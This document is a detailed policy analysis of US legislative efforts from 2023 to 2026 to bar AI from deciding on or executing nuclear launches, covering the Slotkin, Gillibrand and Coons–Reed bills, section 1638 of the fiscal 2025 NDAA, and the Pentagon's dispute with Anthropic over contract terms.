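AI companies can also restrict how the military uses their products through their terms of sale. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang thought the order implied that the department would also reconsider its own earlier restraints.

A vendor whose contract allows "any lawful use" can't rely on a Pentagon policy for protection, because the Pentagon can change the policy and the new use may still be lawful. In January 2026, no federal statute flatly prohibited using AI in a nuclear launch, since section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA only states a policy. The Slotkin bill would make it unlawful to use AI in executing a launch, so a contract for "any lawful use" would exclude it without special wording.

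Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused the new terms. In late 2024 it had been the first major AI lab to agree to work on classified US military networks, and it had signed a $200 million contract with the department the following July. The company would not allow its AI to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was too unreliable to run weapons and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in surveillance. Anthropic did not list nuclear launch separately, but a system that launched nuclear weapons by itself would presumably have counted as a fully autonomous weapon.

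Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had no interest in either use but wanted access for "all lawful purposes". The dispute was therefore more about who could rule out these uses than about what the Pentagon planned to do. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic complained that legal wording in a proposed compromise would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards whenever it liked.

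Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to agree. Officials threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, and to label it a "supply chain risk". Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports that the Pentagon ended its contract with the company and applied the label. By the time Slotkin introduced the bill, Anthropic had filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation, according to MeriTalk.

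### The missile question in the Anthropic talks

The nuclear scenario raised in the talks involved stopping enemy missiles rather than launching American ones. Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, asked Amodei whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down missiles heading for the United States. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dated the exchange to early December and described hypersonic missiles, while The Washington Post placed it in January and described an intercontinental ballistic missile.

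Both reports relied on people close to the administration for the claim that Amodei told the Pentagon to contact Anthropic if that happened. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the company's proposed contract had allowed missile defense. SecurityWeek reported that Michael later gave a version of the scenario on a podcast. In his version, the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He doubted that a human operator could keep up and said the military needed AI for Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile-defense system.

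The nuclear clause would not have resolved this argument, because an interceptor without a nuclear warhead is not a nuclear weapon, even if it is aimed at one. But Michael's scenario suggests how officials might argue against a ban with no waiver, by describing an attack that leaves no time for human action. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," a Pentagon official told Albergotti. That reasoning is much stronger for missile defense than for a nuclear launch, because a defender who waits too long loses the chance to intercept, while a president who waits can still retaliate with submarines. The 2022 posture review likewise states that US forces can ride out a first attack and do not depend on launching before it lands.

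### What changed in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directing national security agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework and its list of forbidden uses.

The public text of the new memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The prohibition ended along with the rest of the guidance. Trump didn't announce that AI could now replace the human in the loop, and a month earlier the administration had promised to keep a human there. A classified annex and a new policy on AI in national security systems are both due within 90 days, and either could contain a new prohibition. If a nuclear rule exists only in the annex, the public can't check its wording.

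Parts of the memorandum could still help protect the president's role. Trump called for "safeguarding the constitutional chain of command", and the definitions describe that chain as a "succession of individuals". An AI system isn't an individual, so it would be hard to comply with the memorandum while giving one the authority to order a launch. Using AI to carry out an order from someone in the chain would not raise the same problem. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which means that someone can monitor them and take corrective action, but that would be little help once a ballistic missile was in flight.

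Other provisions appear to respond to the Anthropic dispute, although the memorandum doesn't name the company. Agencies must make sure that no vendor can disable or block the use of an AI system the military depends on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, with exceptions of up to a year. These requirements make it even harder for vendors to set their own limits on nuclear uses of AI.

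Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to warn that a rushed rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would prevent both, and whether adversaries might deliberately trigger such incidents to turn allies against US bases. None of the letter's six questions mentioned nuclear weapons. The debate over the directive has mostly been about drones and other conventional weapons, so the new version could easily omit a nuclear rule simply because few people had asked for one.

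The Pentagon does not seem to have published the new directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The evidence is thin, since it rests on a lack of announcements. A 2 December article, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), described the department's plans for a new command for unmanned systems without mentioning a new directive, but the article was about the command. The 2023 version still applies unless the department has quietly replaced it.

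### Policy can change without Congress

During the Anthropic dispute, the Pentagon replied that it already had guidelines against mass surveillance and against letting AI decide by itself to kill someone. According to BGR, Slotkin answered that the clash might not have happened if those guidelines had been law, which would have spared the government the cost of removing Anthropic's software. Her answer assumes that a statute is a more reliable commitment than a policy. The Pentagon can withdraw its own policy at any time, but it would need Congress to repeal a statute.

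Slotkin's example supports the bill's other two limits better than the nuclear clause, because Anthropic and the Pentagon never publicly disagreed about launching nuclear weapons. The 2024 framework is better evidence for the clause because it contained an explicit nuclear prohibition, which a president removed after less than two years with a sentence that didn't mention nuclear weapons.

The underlying pledge has survived a change of president, and Trump officials have repeated it several times. A president also has a reason to keep it, since an AI system that could launch nuclear weapons on its own would take away some of the president's power. An open reversal therefore seems unlikely. It seems more likely that the Pentagon would gradually accept less human involvement while still using the phrase "in the loop", which the posture review doesn't define. The Pentagon could also reinterpret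 a statute, especially one that leaves "execution" undefined, but it could not rewrite the text.

The clause is also stricter than existing policy, which the redundancy objection overlooks. The posture review and the 2024 framework required a human in the loop, while the clause forbids AI in execution even when a human is involved. This extra restriction would barely constrain the Pentagon if it has no plans to use AI at that stage, but if it does have such plans, the clause is not redundant.

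Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update of Directive 3000.09 as a Pentagon official under Biden, told NOTUS that he wasn't especially worried about the rewrite. He trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, and he said the current directive was written to adapt to new technology. Even so, he thought Congress could make a difference by writing into law the human role in decisions to use force.

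## What had Congress done about AI and nuclear launch before 2026?

When Slotkin introduced the bill, members of Congress had been trying for almost three years to write the human role in a nuclear launch into law. They first proposed a ban on spending, in 2023. Congress passed only one of their proposals, a statement of policy, at the end of 2024.

| Date | Proposal | Main rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
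| April and May 2023 | H.R. 2894 and S. 1394 | No federal money for an autonomous weapon to launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control | Never left committee |
| June and July 2023 | Lieu amendment to the fiscal 2024 NDAA | The Secretary of Defense must ensure meaningful human control of any launch | Did not become law |
| September 2023 | Lieu amendment to the defense spending bill | No money from that act for a launch without meaningful human control | Did not become law |
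| June 2024 | Section 1627 of the House's fiscal 2025 NDAA | US policy is to keep a human "in the loop" | Negotiators rewrote it |
| July 2024 | Markey amendment SA 3035 | The same policy, for the Senate's bill | No vote |
| December 2024 | Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA | US policy is that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards | Became law |

### The 2023 bill

On 26 April 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 2894, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced an almost identical bill, S. 1394, on 1 May with Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders. ChatGPT had been released about five months earlier, and Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear*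 (2023) described a flurry of activity on AI in Congress that spring.

The bill would have barred spending federal funds from any fiscal year on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system that lacked "meaningful human control", or on having such a system "select or engage targets" for a launch. Because it covered all federal funds, it would have applied to the CIA and the White House as well as the Pentagon, while the Slotkin bill covers only the Pentagon. Both bills restrict use but not development.

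Meaningful human control meant that people controlled "the selection and engagement of targets" and also "the time, location, and manner of use". The sponsors took their definition of an autonomous weapon from Directive 3000.09. They fixed the definition as it stood on the day the bill became law, so the Pentagon could not have changed the reach of the statute by rewriting the directive. (The Senate bill's findings cite the 2012 version, which the Pentagon had replaced three months earlier.)

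These two definitions are hard to reconcile. If an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets with no further human intervention, a human seems able to control the selection and engagement only if the decision to switch the weapon on counts as control. So although the bill seemed to allow autonomous nuclear weapons under human control, it would have come close to banning them completely.

The bill's spending limit applied only to weapons systems, though, so it would have covered rather few systems. Government Executive described the bill more broadly, writing that it sought a human element in all the protocols and systems governing nuclear weapons. The limit would not have covered a program that warned of an attack, or one that drafted target lists for human planners. Even though the bill mentioned selecting targets, a program that only drafts lists can't engage them.

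A more serious gap concerned a machine that carried out a prepared strike plan after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Under the directive, that machine might count as only semi-autonomous. The sponsors' test included control over the *time* of use, which should have ruled out such a machine. But the test applied only to autonomous weapons, so a lawyer who classed the machine as semi-autonomous would not have applied it.

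The Slotkin clause would forbid that machine if it used AI. The 2023 bill was stricter about devices without AI. Its binding section did not mention AI, so it would have covered a crude device that used hand-written rules to pick its own targets and fire.

The bill also contained a "sense of Congress", a formal opinion without legal force, that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The binding section was narrower. It would not have covered an AI system ordering a launch that human crews carried out, because no autonomous weapon would have been involved. Markey and Lieu evidently saw this gap, but they addressed it only in the sense of Congress. The nuclear clause of the Slotkin bill has much the same gap, at least on the narrow reading of "execution".

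### Why the sponsors wanted it

The sponsors presented much of the bill as existing policy. Their findings quoted the human-in-the-loop pledge from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and cited the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up in the fiscal 2019 NDAA. The commission had recommended that the United States "clearly and publicly affirm" its policy that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and that it seek similar commitments from Russia and China. This advice supported the bill's aim more than its method, because affirming a policy is a much weaker step than banning spending.

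The sponsors' other argument in the findings was based on the law of war. They cited a treaty rule against indiscriminate weapons and a report in which Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic argued that robots lack the compassion and judgment to treat people humanely. The sponsors concluded that autonomous nuclear weapons without meaningful human control "cannot properly adhere to international humanitarian law".

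The findings' warning about firestorms and failed harvests applies to any nuclear launch, whether a person or a program orders it. The claim that "human legal judgment" is essential in nuclear command is more specific to machines. The law of war requires someone to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage, and the sponsors thought that a person had to do it. Because this argument is about who should decide, it supports the bill's non-binding sentence about launch decisions more directly than it supports the limit on weapons systems.

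### What happened to the bill

Congress never passed the bill, although some web pages describe it as law. The Senate sent S. 1394 to its Armed Services Committee on the day Markey introduced it, and ProPublica's page on the bill lists no major action after that. The House sent H.R. 2894 to its Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees, where it also stalled. Lieu gained support for the House bill over time, and the bill-tracking site LegiScan lists 21 Democrats and 5 Republicans among its sponsors. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

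Few bills pass on their own, so this failure is weak evidence of opposition to the idea. Lieu soon turned to the annual defense bill.

### Lieu's amendments to the defense bills

In late June 2023, Lieu submitted an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (2023), the House's draft of the fiscal 2024 NDAA. The amendment would have required the Secretary of Defense to "ensure that meaningful human control is required to launch any nuclear weapon". It kept the April bill's definition of human control but applied that definition to any weapon system, autonomous or not.

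That change closed the gap for the machine with a prepared strike plan. People would have had to control the timing of any nuclear launch, regardless of whether the launcher was legally classed as autonomous, semi-autonomous or neither. The amendment also replaced the funding mechanism with a direct duty on one official. It was probably the strongest text on launch itself that members of Congress wrote before 2026, though it dropped the April bill's separate limit on selecting targets.

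Less than two weeks later, on 10 July, Lieu filed a revised version that kept only the sentence about the Secretary's duty and dropped the definition. The Pentagon could then have adopted any reasonable definition of "meaningful human control". An official could have argued that a president who switched on an automatic system during a crisis was exercising meaningful control over everything the system did later. The longer version would have made that argument much harder, because it required human control of the time of use.

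According to Fox News, the amendment had supporters in both parties, including Republicans Juan Ciscomani of Arizona and Zachary Nunn of Iowa and four Democrats, among them Beyer and Seth Moulton of Massachusetts. Fox also reported that senior military leaders said they were already following the idea. As evidence, it cited AI advisers at US Central Command, who said they wanted humans to have the final say in *tactical* decisions. Central Command runs operations in the Middle East and is not in charge of nuclear forces, so their remarks are weak evidence about nuclear launch.

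Fox News counted more than 1,300 proposed amendments to the bill that year. The House Rules Committee decides which ones members may offer on the floor, and its report, *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R. 2670)* (2023), limited debate to the amendments printed in it. That first list had 290 amendments, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Amendments to H.R. 2670*, and Lieu's was not among them.

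Being on the list mattered because the House approved the listed amendments in large batches, four by voice vote and a fifth by 399 to 31. The list included an amendment from Buck on the Pentagon's scattered AI offices, so the committee hadn't excluded AI as a subject. It also included minor matters, such as an amendment barring foreign-grown cut flowers from official display in the Pentagon's public areas. The committee did not explain why it left out Lieu's amendment. Its members may have disliked the rule, thought it unnecessary or simply been choosing among a very large number of proposals.

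Lieu tried again in September with an *Amendment to H.R. 4365, as Reported* (2023), the bill that funds the Pentagon for the year. The one-sentence amendment was another funding ban, which barred the use of the act's money to launch a nuclear weapon "without meaningful human control". It did not define that phrase either, and it would have expired with that year's funding. It did not become law. When Congress passed a provision in December 2024, Sunny Gandhi of Encode, the advocacy group that had lobbied for it, said that until then there had been "zero laws governing AI use in nuclear weapons systems".

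### "Human in the loop" enters the defense bill

In 2024, supporters of a rule on AI and nuclear launch asked for less than they had before. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research and advocacy group, summarized section 1627 of the House's draft fiscal 2025 NDAA as declaring a US policy of keeping a "human in the loop" for critical nuclear weapons decisions. The House passed the bill, H.R. 8070, on 14 June 2024, according to the bill-tracking site BillSponsor.

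Markey tried to put the same policy into the Senate's bill. He submitted amendment SA 3035 on 23 July with Sanders, Warren and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. The one-sentence amendment, printed in the *Congressional Record*, would have made it US policy to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

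The sentence came almost word for word from the 2022 posture review. It left out the spending ban, the limit on targeting and the definition of human control that had been in Markey's own bill a year earlier. But it did cover "informing" the president, while the 2023 bill had not covered warning or advice.

The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which meant that Markey could call it up later, not that the Senate had rejected it. He never got the chance because the Senate did not pass its own version of the act that year. Instead, leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees worked out a compromise text.

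Only the House had passed the provision when negotiators wrote the compromise defense bill. Mondaq's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* traces section 1638 of the compromise to the House bill and explains that the negotiators added a sense of Congress and modified the statement of policy. The House Armed Services Committee released the compromise on 7 December 2024, Congress passed it on 18 December, and President Biden signed it on 23 December.

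Encode says it helped develop "key aspects" of section 1638. It led a coalition that included former defense officials, former National Security Council staff, arms control experts and AI safety researchers, and it worked with the offices of both Armed Services Committees. It credits Markey, Lieu and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, as the provision's champions in Congress. As an advocacy group, Encode has an interest in claiming success, but the earlier bills and amendments support the credit it gives to Markey and Lieu.

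### What section 1638 contains

The full text, reproduced in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, has two subsections, a sense of Congress followed by a statement of policy. The whole section is titled a "sense of Congress" on using AI "to support strategic deterrence", and the first subsection is mostly favorable to AI.

In that subsection, Congress states its opinion that AI could strengthen the security of strategic communications and early-warning networks. AI could also make planning more efficient, and so reduce the risk of collateral damage, and improve the computer models that experts use to check that aging warheads still work, according to the subsection. Congress also asks for "particular care" that AI doesn't make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

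Encode reads the section as allowing AI in early warning and communications, and nothing in the section prohibits either use. Congress's wording is a little narrower, since it refers to the *security* of the networks. That describes software that protects a warning network from hackers better than software that judges whether a missile attack is real. However, the Pentagon did not need permission for the second kind, because no statute had forbidden it.

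The endorsement of AI in planning is a bigger change from 2023. Markey and Lieu had wanted to stop autonomous weapons from selecting nuclear targets. Less than two years later, Congress was encouraging the use of AI to help produce strike options, because it might spare civilians. The two positions are compatible, since software that helps a planner is not a weapon.

The statement of policy in the second subsection is that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The three it lists are the functioning of the weapons, the "validation of communications from command authorities" (checks that an order is genuine), and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons.

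### From a human in the loop to positive human actions

The new phrase is stronger than the old one in one respect. It clearly excludes a system that receives the president's order and fires the missiles after a countdown unless an officer presses a button to stop it. The officer is arguably in the loop, but the launch doesn't depend on any positive action by the crew. Today's missile crews clearly meet the new standard because they have to turn their keys.

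The new phrase is weaker in another respect. Section 1638 covers human action only in executing the president's decision, while the House text and Markey's amendment also covered people's part in informing the president. An AI system could detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response with nobody checking its work, and this would still satisfy the principle of positive human actions as long as people carried out the president's order.

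The negotiators probably had this in mind. A policy that required a human in every critical step of warning would have fit poorly with a paragraph supporting the use of AI in the warning networks, which they added when they changed the policy. STRATCOM also wanted AI for the informing stage, as General Cotton told the Senate three months later. The connection is an inference from the text, and no public explanation from the negotiators confirms it.

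Section 1638 is ambiguous even about execution, because it does not specify who must act, how many people must act or when. If a president armed an automatic system at the start of a crisis, the system's defenders could call the arming a positive human action. Critics would answer that arming a system in case of a future attack is different from executing a decision to launch. They would have the stronger argument, since the section calls for actions "in execution of" a decision. The plural "actions" might also suggest more than one step, though the plural alone is weak evidence.

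### What the policy does not forbid

Several summaries gave section 1638 more force than it has. The Center for AI Policy described it as directing that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control". The 2023 bill used that standard, but the phrase does not appear in section 1638. Encode wrote that the section kept "final authorization" in human hands, but the text concerns how people carry out the president's decision and assumes that a president makes one. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) reported that the policy required positive human action, and linked it to the position Biden and China's government had taken on the same question.

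Under the section, AI "should" not compromise the principle of requiring human action. This is weaker than an order that a human must act, both because it uses "should" and because it protects only a principle. Congress attached no penalty, limit on funds or duty to report, and it did not define AI. Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* that the AI provisions across the whole act "do not substantially regulate the use of AI".

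The section still lets the Pentagon use AI to interpret warning data, rank strike options, choose aim points or route a launch order. The Pentagon may also use AI in the execution stage, for instance to unlock a missile after a crew has turned its keys. The Slotkin clause would forbid that last use.

Strictly speaking, even a fully automatic launch system would not violate section 1638, because the section declares a policy and sets no rule. The system would contradict that policy, so members of Congress who objected to it could cite the statute, as could a Pentagon official who wanted to refuse to build it. The Pentagon cannot withdraw the statute, as it could the pledge in the posture review. But a superior could tell the official that the system respected the principle in some other way.

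### Did the fiscal 2026 act add anything?

The NDAA does not appear to have added a rule on AI in nuclear command. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) described the major provisions among the act's nearly two dozen on AI, and none of those concerned nuclear launch. The Federation of American Scientists' overview of the act, which focused on nuclear issues, did not mention AI in nuclear command either.

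Congress did take an interest in nuclear weapons. It told the Air Force to report progress on the B-21 bomber in six-month increments, brought forward the first deployment of a nuclear-armed cruise missile by two years and created a program to develop new or modified weapons in five years. The act also had a section on AI at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds and maintains the warheads, but that section doesn't deal with launching them. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 3117*, it lets the agency support outside research on AI for national security if the agency recovers the full cost and its nuclear work doesn't suffer.

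Two of the general AI provisions could still affect nuclear command. Section 1535 called for an AI Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The committee must propose a strategy for advanced AI, with guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making", and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Nuclear launch would be a natural subject for the committee, but Congress did not tell it to address the subject. As of the end of June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee had been set up.

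Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Only systems with at least 500 users a year count as major, and the requirement leaves out systems still in research or testing. A tool that a few dozen officers used in a warning center or command post could fall below the threshold, even if much depended on it. Basumallik and colleagues object more generally that the most powerful systems might have very few users.

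The House passed the act 312 to 112 and the Senate passed it 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Committee leaders had again negotiated the final text among themselves, but this time each chamber had first passed its own version.

### The law on the eve of the Slotkin bill

On 16 March 2026, the federal statute on AI and nuclear launch was section 1638. By law, the Pentagon also had to tell Congress about changes and waivers under Directive 3000.09. That requirement might have given the committees some notice of an autonomous launch system but would not have stopped one. The flat prohibition in force that day was in Biden's 2024 framework, which Trump could cancel and soon did.

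No statute barred the Pentagon from letting AI decide on or carry out a nuclear launch, or denied money for either. Slotkin was therefore proposing a ban that Congress had so far declined to enact. The nuclear clause in her bill returned to a binding rule like the one in the 2023 bill, but it referred to AI instead of autonomous weapons and left out the test of meaningful human control.

The earlier attempts also gave Slotkin a practical reason to try to get her ban into the committees' first drafts. Lieu's and Markey's amendments never got a floor vote in the 2023 and 2024 defense authorization debates. The one provision that became law was already in the House bill before floor debate began, and negotiators still rewrote it.

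## What became of the ban in the 2027 defense authorization bill?

The Senate's draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, which the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June 2026, includes a ban on AI in nuclear launches. It bars AI from *deciding* on a launch, whereas Slotkin's nuclear clause bars AI from *executing* one. The House passed its own bill in July, and the two chambers do not appear to have published a common text by early December.

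Two other bills came between Slotkin's and the committee's. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, on 2 June. Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island, also Democrats, introduced S. 4707, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, on 8 June. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and Coons is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the defense spending bill, so their text had a better chance than most of being adopted.

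| Version | Date in 2026 | What it bars |
|---|---|---|
| Slotkin, S. 4113 | 17 March | AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon" |
| Gillibrand, S. 4656 | 2 June | The same, plus AI "for the selection of targets" for nuclear use |
| Coons and Reed, S. 4707 | 8 June | AI or autonomy "for the decision to initiate the launch of a nuclear weapon" |
| Senate committee's NDAA, S. 4784 | 10 June | AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" |

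Both June bills seem to have drawn on Slotkin's. Gillibrand kept Slotkin's phrase about execution word for word. Coons and Reed rewrote the nuclear item, but they kept Slotkin's list of three forbidden uses in the same order and the phrase "individualized, articulable legal basis" in the item on surveillance.

### Gillibrand's ban on choosing targets

Gillibrand's addition would constrain the Pentagon more than the rest of the nuclear ban, because planners might well want AI's help with targeting, while crews have little use for it in launching missiles. The addition would also reverse part of Congress's 2024 endorsement of AI in planning.

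The scope of the targeting ban depends on whether recommending a target counts as selecting it. Suppose software ranks 200 enemy bases and an officer approves the top 40. The officer has used AI "for the selection of targets" in the ordinary sense. But elsewhere the bill treats "target recommendation" as a separate use of AI, which the Pentagon may employ in lethal operations if a senior official approves. Section 4 also makes it Pentagon policy that AI may support recommendations but "may not substitute for accountable human judgment". A Pentagon lawyer could cite both passages to argue that AI may propose nuclear targets as long as a person picks them. That argument is plausible, but it would leave the ban with little effect, because a person could approve whatever list the software produced.

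Gillibrand's Senate bill also has exceptions that Slotkin's lacks. The Pentagon could still use AI to protect its networks and weapons systems from "malicious cyber activity", or to warn of a specific and credible threat to its installations. Gillibrand probably wrote these exceptions mainly for the limit on surveillance, since another exception covers uses to which "the person concerned" has consented. But they also apply to the nuclear ban, and they would settle whether it covers software that checks a launch order for signs of hacking, which is one of the harder questions about Slotkin's clause. Such software would be legal even on a broad reading of "execution". The cyber exception would not protect software that routed the order around a satellite destroyed by a missile, because a missile strike is not cyber activity.

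Like Slotkin's clause, Gillibrand's nuclear ban covers the use of AI but not its development. Her separate limit on autonomous weapons would also stop the Pentagon from developing or buying them, with some exceptions, so it would be illegal even to build a nuclear force that chose its own targets. A machine that launched a prepared strike plan might escape that limit, in which case the Pentagon could build it but not use it. The bill copies Directive 3000.09's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which includes software that controls the "timing of when to fire", and exempts such weapons if the Secretary of Defense certifies that they have passed legal review and testing.

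### A forbidden use that officials may approve

Section 3 of Gillibrand's bill creates an approval process for "high-consequence" uses of AI, including nuclear targeting and launch. Before the Pentagon could deploy such a system, an official no lower than an undersecretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that it met requirements including realistic testing, a legal review, a record of how the system could fail, and procedures for operators to override it. The Pentagon would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed a new category of system. In extraordinary circumstances, it could wait until 48 hours after deployment.

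Section 6 forbids the same nuclear uses outright, so an AI launch system approved under the bill's own process would apparently still be banned.

Responsible Statecraft's article on military AI bills included a complaint that "prohibit" is a misleading word. The complaint is fair if applied to section 3 alone, because an undersecretary could approve AI for launching nuclear weapons after enough tests, and Congress might learn of it two days later. It is much weaker when applied to section 6, which says the department "may not" use AI for these purposes and provides no waiver. Section 6's exceptions for particular kinds of weapon apply only to the limit on autonomous weapons.

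When the two sections are read together, section 6 should prevail. Under section 3, officials may approve a system only if it meets the requirements, but they do not have to approve every system that does. One requirement is a legal review, and any competent reviewer would notice section 6.

The nuclear entry in section 3 could still require a senior official's approval for some AI that the ban allows. For example, AI that protected launch messages from hackers would fall under the ban's cybersecurity exception, but it might still count as AI used in executing a launch. The entry also brings nuclear targeting and launch under section 4's rule on human judgment.

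The overlap would do harm if Congress passed only part of the bill, as it often does when it adds bills to the NDAA. Without section 6, AI for nuclear launch would become a risky use that an undersecretary could approve, and the complaint in Responsible Statecraft would be right. Gillibrand could fix this by adding a few words to section 3 that exclude any use section 6 forbids.

### Coons and Reed's ban on the decision

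Coons and Reed would write their ban into Title 10 as part of a long new section on military AI. It would close the biggest gap in the Slotkin clause by preventing an AI system from ordering a launch for human crews to carry out, because the order itself would count as the forbidden decision.

Unlike the Slotkin clause, it also stops applying once a president has decided to launch, so AI could then unlock and fire the missiles with no crew involved. The principle of "positive human actions" in section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA would weigh against such a system, but that section is only a statement of policy.

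The ban covers "autonomy" as well as AI. It would therefore apply to the crude doomsday trigger, as long as what the trigger does counts as a decision. The Slotkin clause might not cover the trigger, because the trigger isn't AI.

That condition is open to argument, because a president who armed the trigger in advance could claim to have already made the decision. Critics could point to the word "initiate" and reply that no missile would move until the machine acted. They would probably win that argument, but under the Slotkin clause they would not need to make it.

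The word "for" is also unclear. It almost certainly doesn't extend the ban to everything that informs the decision, although software that warns a president of an attack is, loosely speaking, used "for the decision" to respond. A ban that broad would forbid AI in missile warning and in drafting strike options, both of which the Slotkin clause allows. It would also conflict with the section containing the ban, which would commit the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI as far as practicable, and with the plans Strategic Command has described to use AI for this kind of support.

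Another oddity is that Coons and Reed's Senate bill forbids the *Secretary of Defense* to use AI to decide whether to launch, although the president makes that decision. The text would not stop White House staff from asking an AI system whether to launch. Courts would presumably still give the ban some effect by reading it to bar the Pentagon from supplying or running a system that takes the president's place. The Slotkin clause fits the Pentagon better because Pentagon crews carry out launches.

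#### The opening phrase

The list of forbidden uses opens with "Except as may be provided in another statute". The phrase does not give the Pentagon a waiver. It seems at first to add nothing, because Congress can always make an exception to one statute by passing another.

It could still affect how lawyers read vague laws. Courts are usually reluctant to conclude that one statute has overridden another without saying so. This opening would make it easier for a government lawyer to argue that a broadly worded law, such as an authorization to use military force, had made an exception to the ban. The danger seems small for nuclear launch, since section 1638 weighs against that reading.

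The bill's other exceptions do not weaken the nuclear ban. They exempt ten categories of system from the bill's general policy, requirements and review process, but not from its list of forbidden uses. Even the most permissive exception, for a weapon that nobody continuously monitors, would not let the weapon make the decision to launch a nuclear strike. That exception applies only if the Secretary finds the weapon safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives and no defense committee objects within 30 days.

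Coons and Reed would also require a yearly report to Congress until January 2037 on how the Pentagon was administering the section, including the ban. The report would not have to list the AI tools in nuclear command, but it would give the committees a regular chance to ask about them. Slotkin's bill requires no report on its nuclear clause.

### What changes in the test cases

The table below applies the four wordings to the six uses of AI discussed earlier, and to two more that a ban on execution and a ban on decisions would treat differently. It uses the narrower reading of each text. "Allowed" means only that the ban does not apply; another rule might still prohibit the use.

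| Use of AI | Slotkin | Gillibrand | Coons and Reed | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging incoming missiles | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Drafting strike options | Allowed | Disputed if the software proposes targets | Allowed | Allowed |
| Selecting targets | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Authenticating or relaying the order | Allowed, unless the software unlocks the weapon | Allowed, unless the software unlocks the weapon | Allowed | Allowed |
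| Launching automatically if leaders are killed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Guiding or fuzing a warhead | Guidance allowed, fuzing forbidden | Guidance allowed, fuzing forbidden | Allowed | Guidance allowed, fuzing disputed |
| Ordering a launch that crews carry out | Allowed | Allowed by the ban, but against the bill's policy | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Firing missiles on a president's order, without crews | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

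Missile warning is the only use of AI that all four texts treat the same way. None of them would address the worry that a false alarm from an AI system could lead a president to order a launch by mistake.

The last two rows matter most. The president already has strong reasons to guard the role that a decision ban protects. An execution ban protects the role of the crews, who have no comparable power to defend it, so Slotkin's wording would add more to existing practice. But an AI system that chose to start a nuclear war would be a worse failure than one that carried out a lawful order, and only the decision ban clearly forbids that choice. One sentence could easily include both bans, but no version from 2026 combines them.

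### The Senate committee's draft

Slotkin had told NOTUS that she expected the committee's base text to include her language. It did include a nuclear ban, but Liang reports that the Republican majority accepted Coons and Reed's wording for it.

The dates suggest the leaders had settled the matter before most senators saw it. Coons and Reed introduced their bill on 8 June, the day the committee's subcommittees began work. The full committee considered the draft in closed session on 9 and 10 June and approved it 18 to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). That vote was on the entire defense bill, so it doesn't measure support for the ban.

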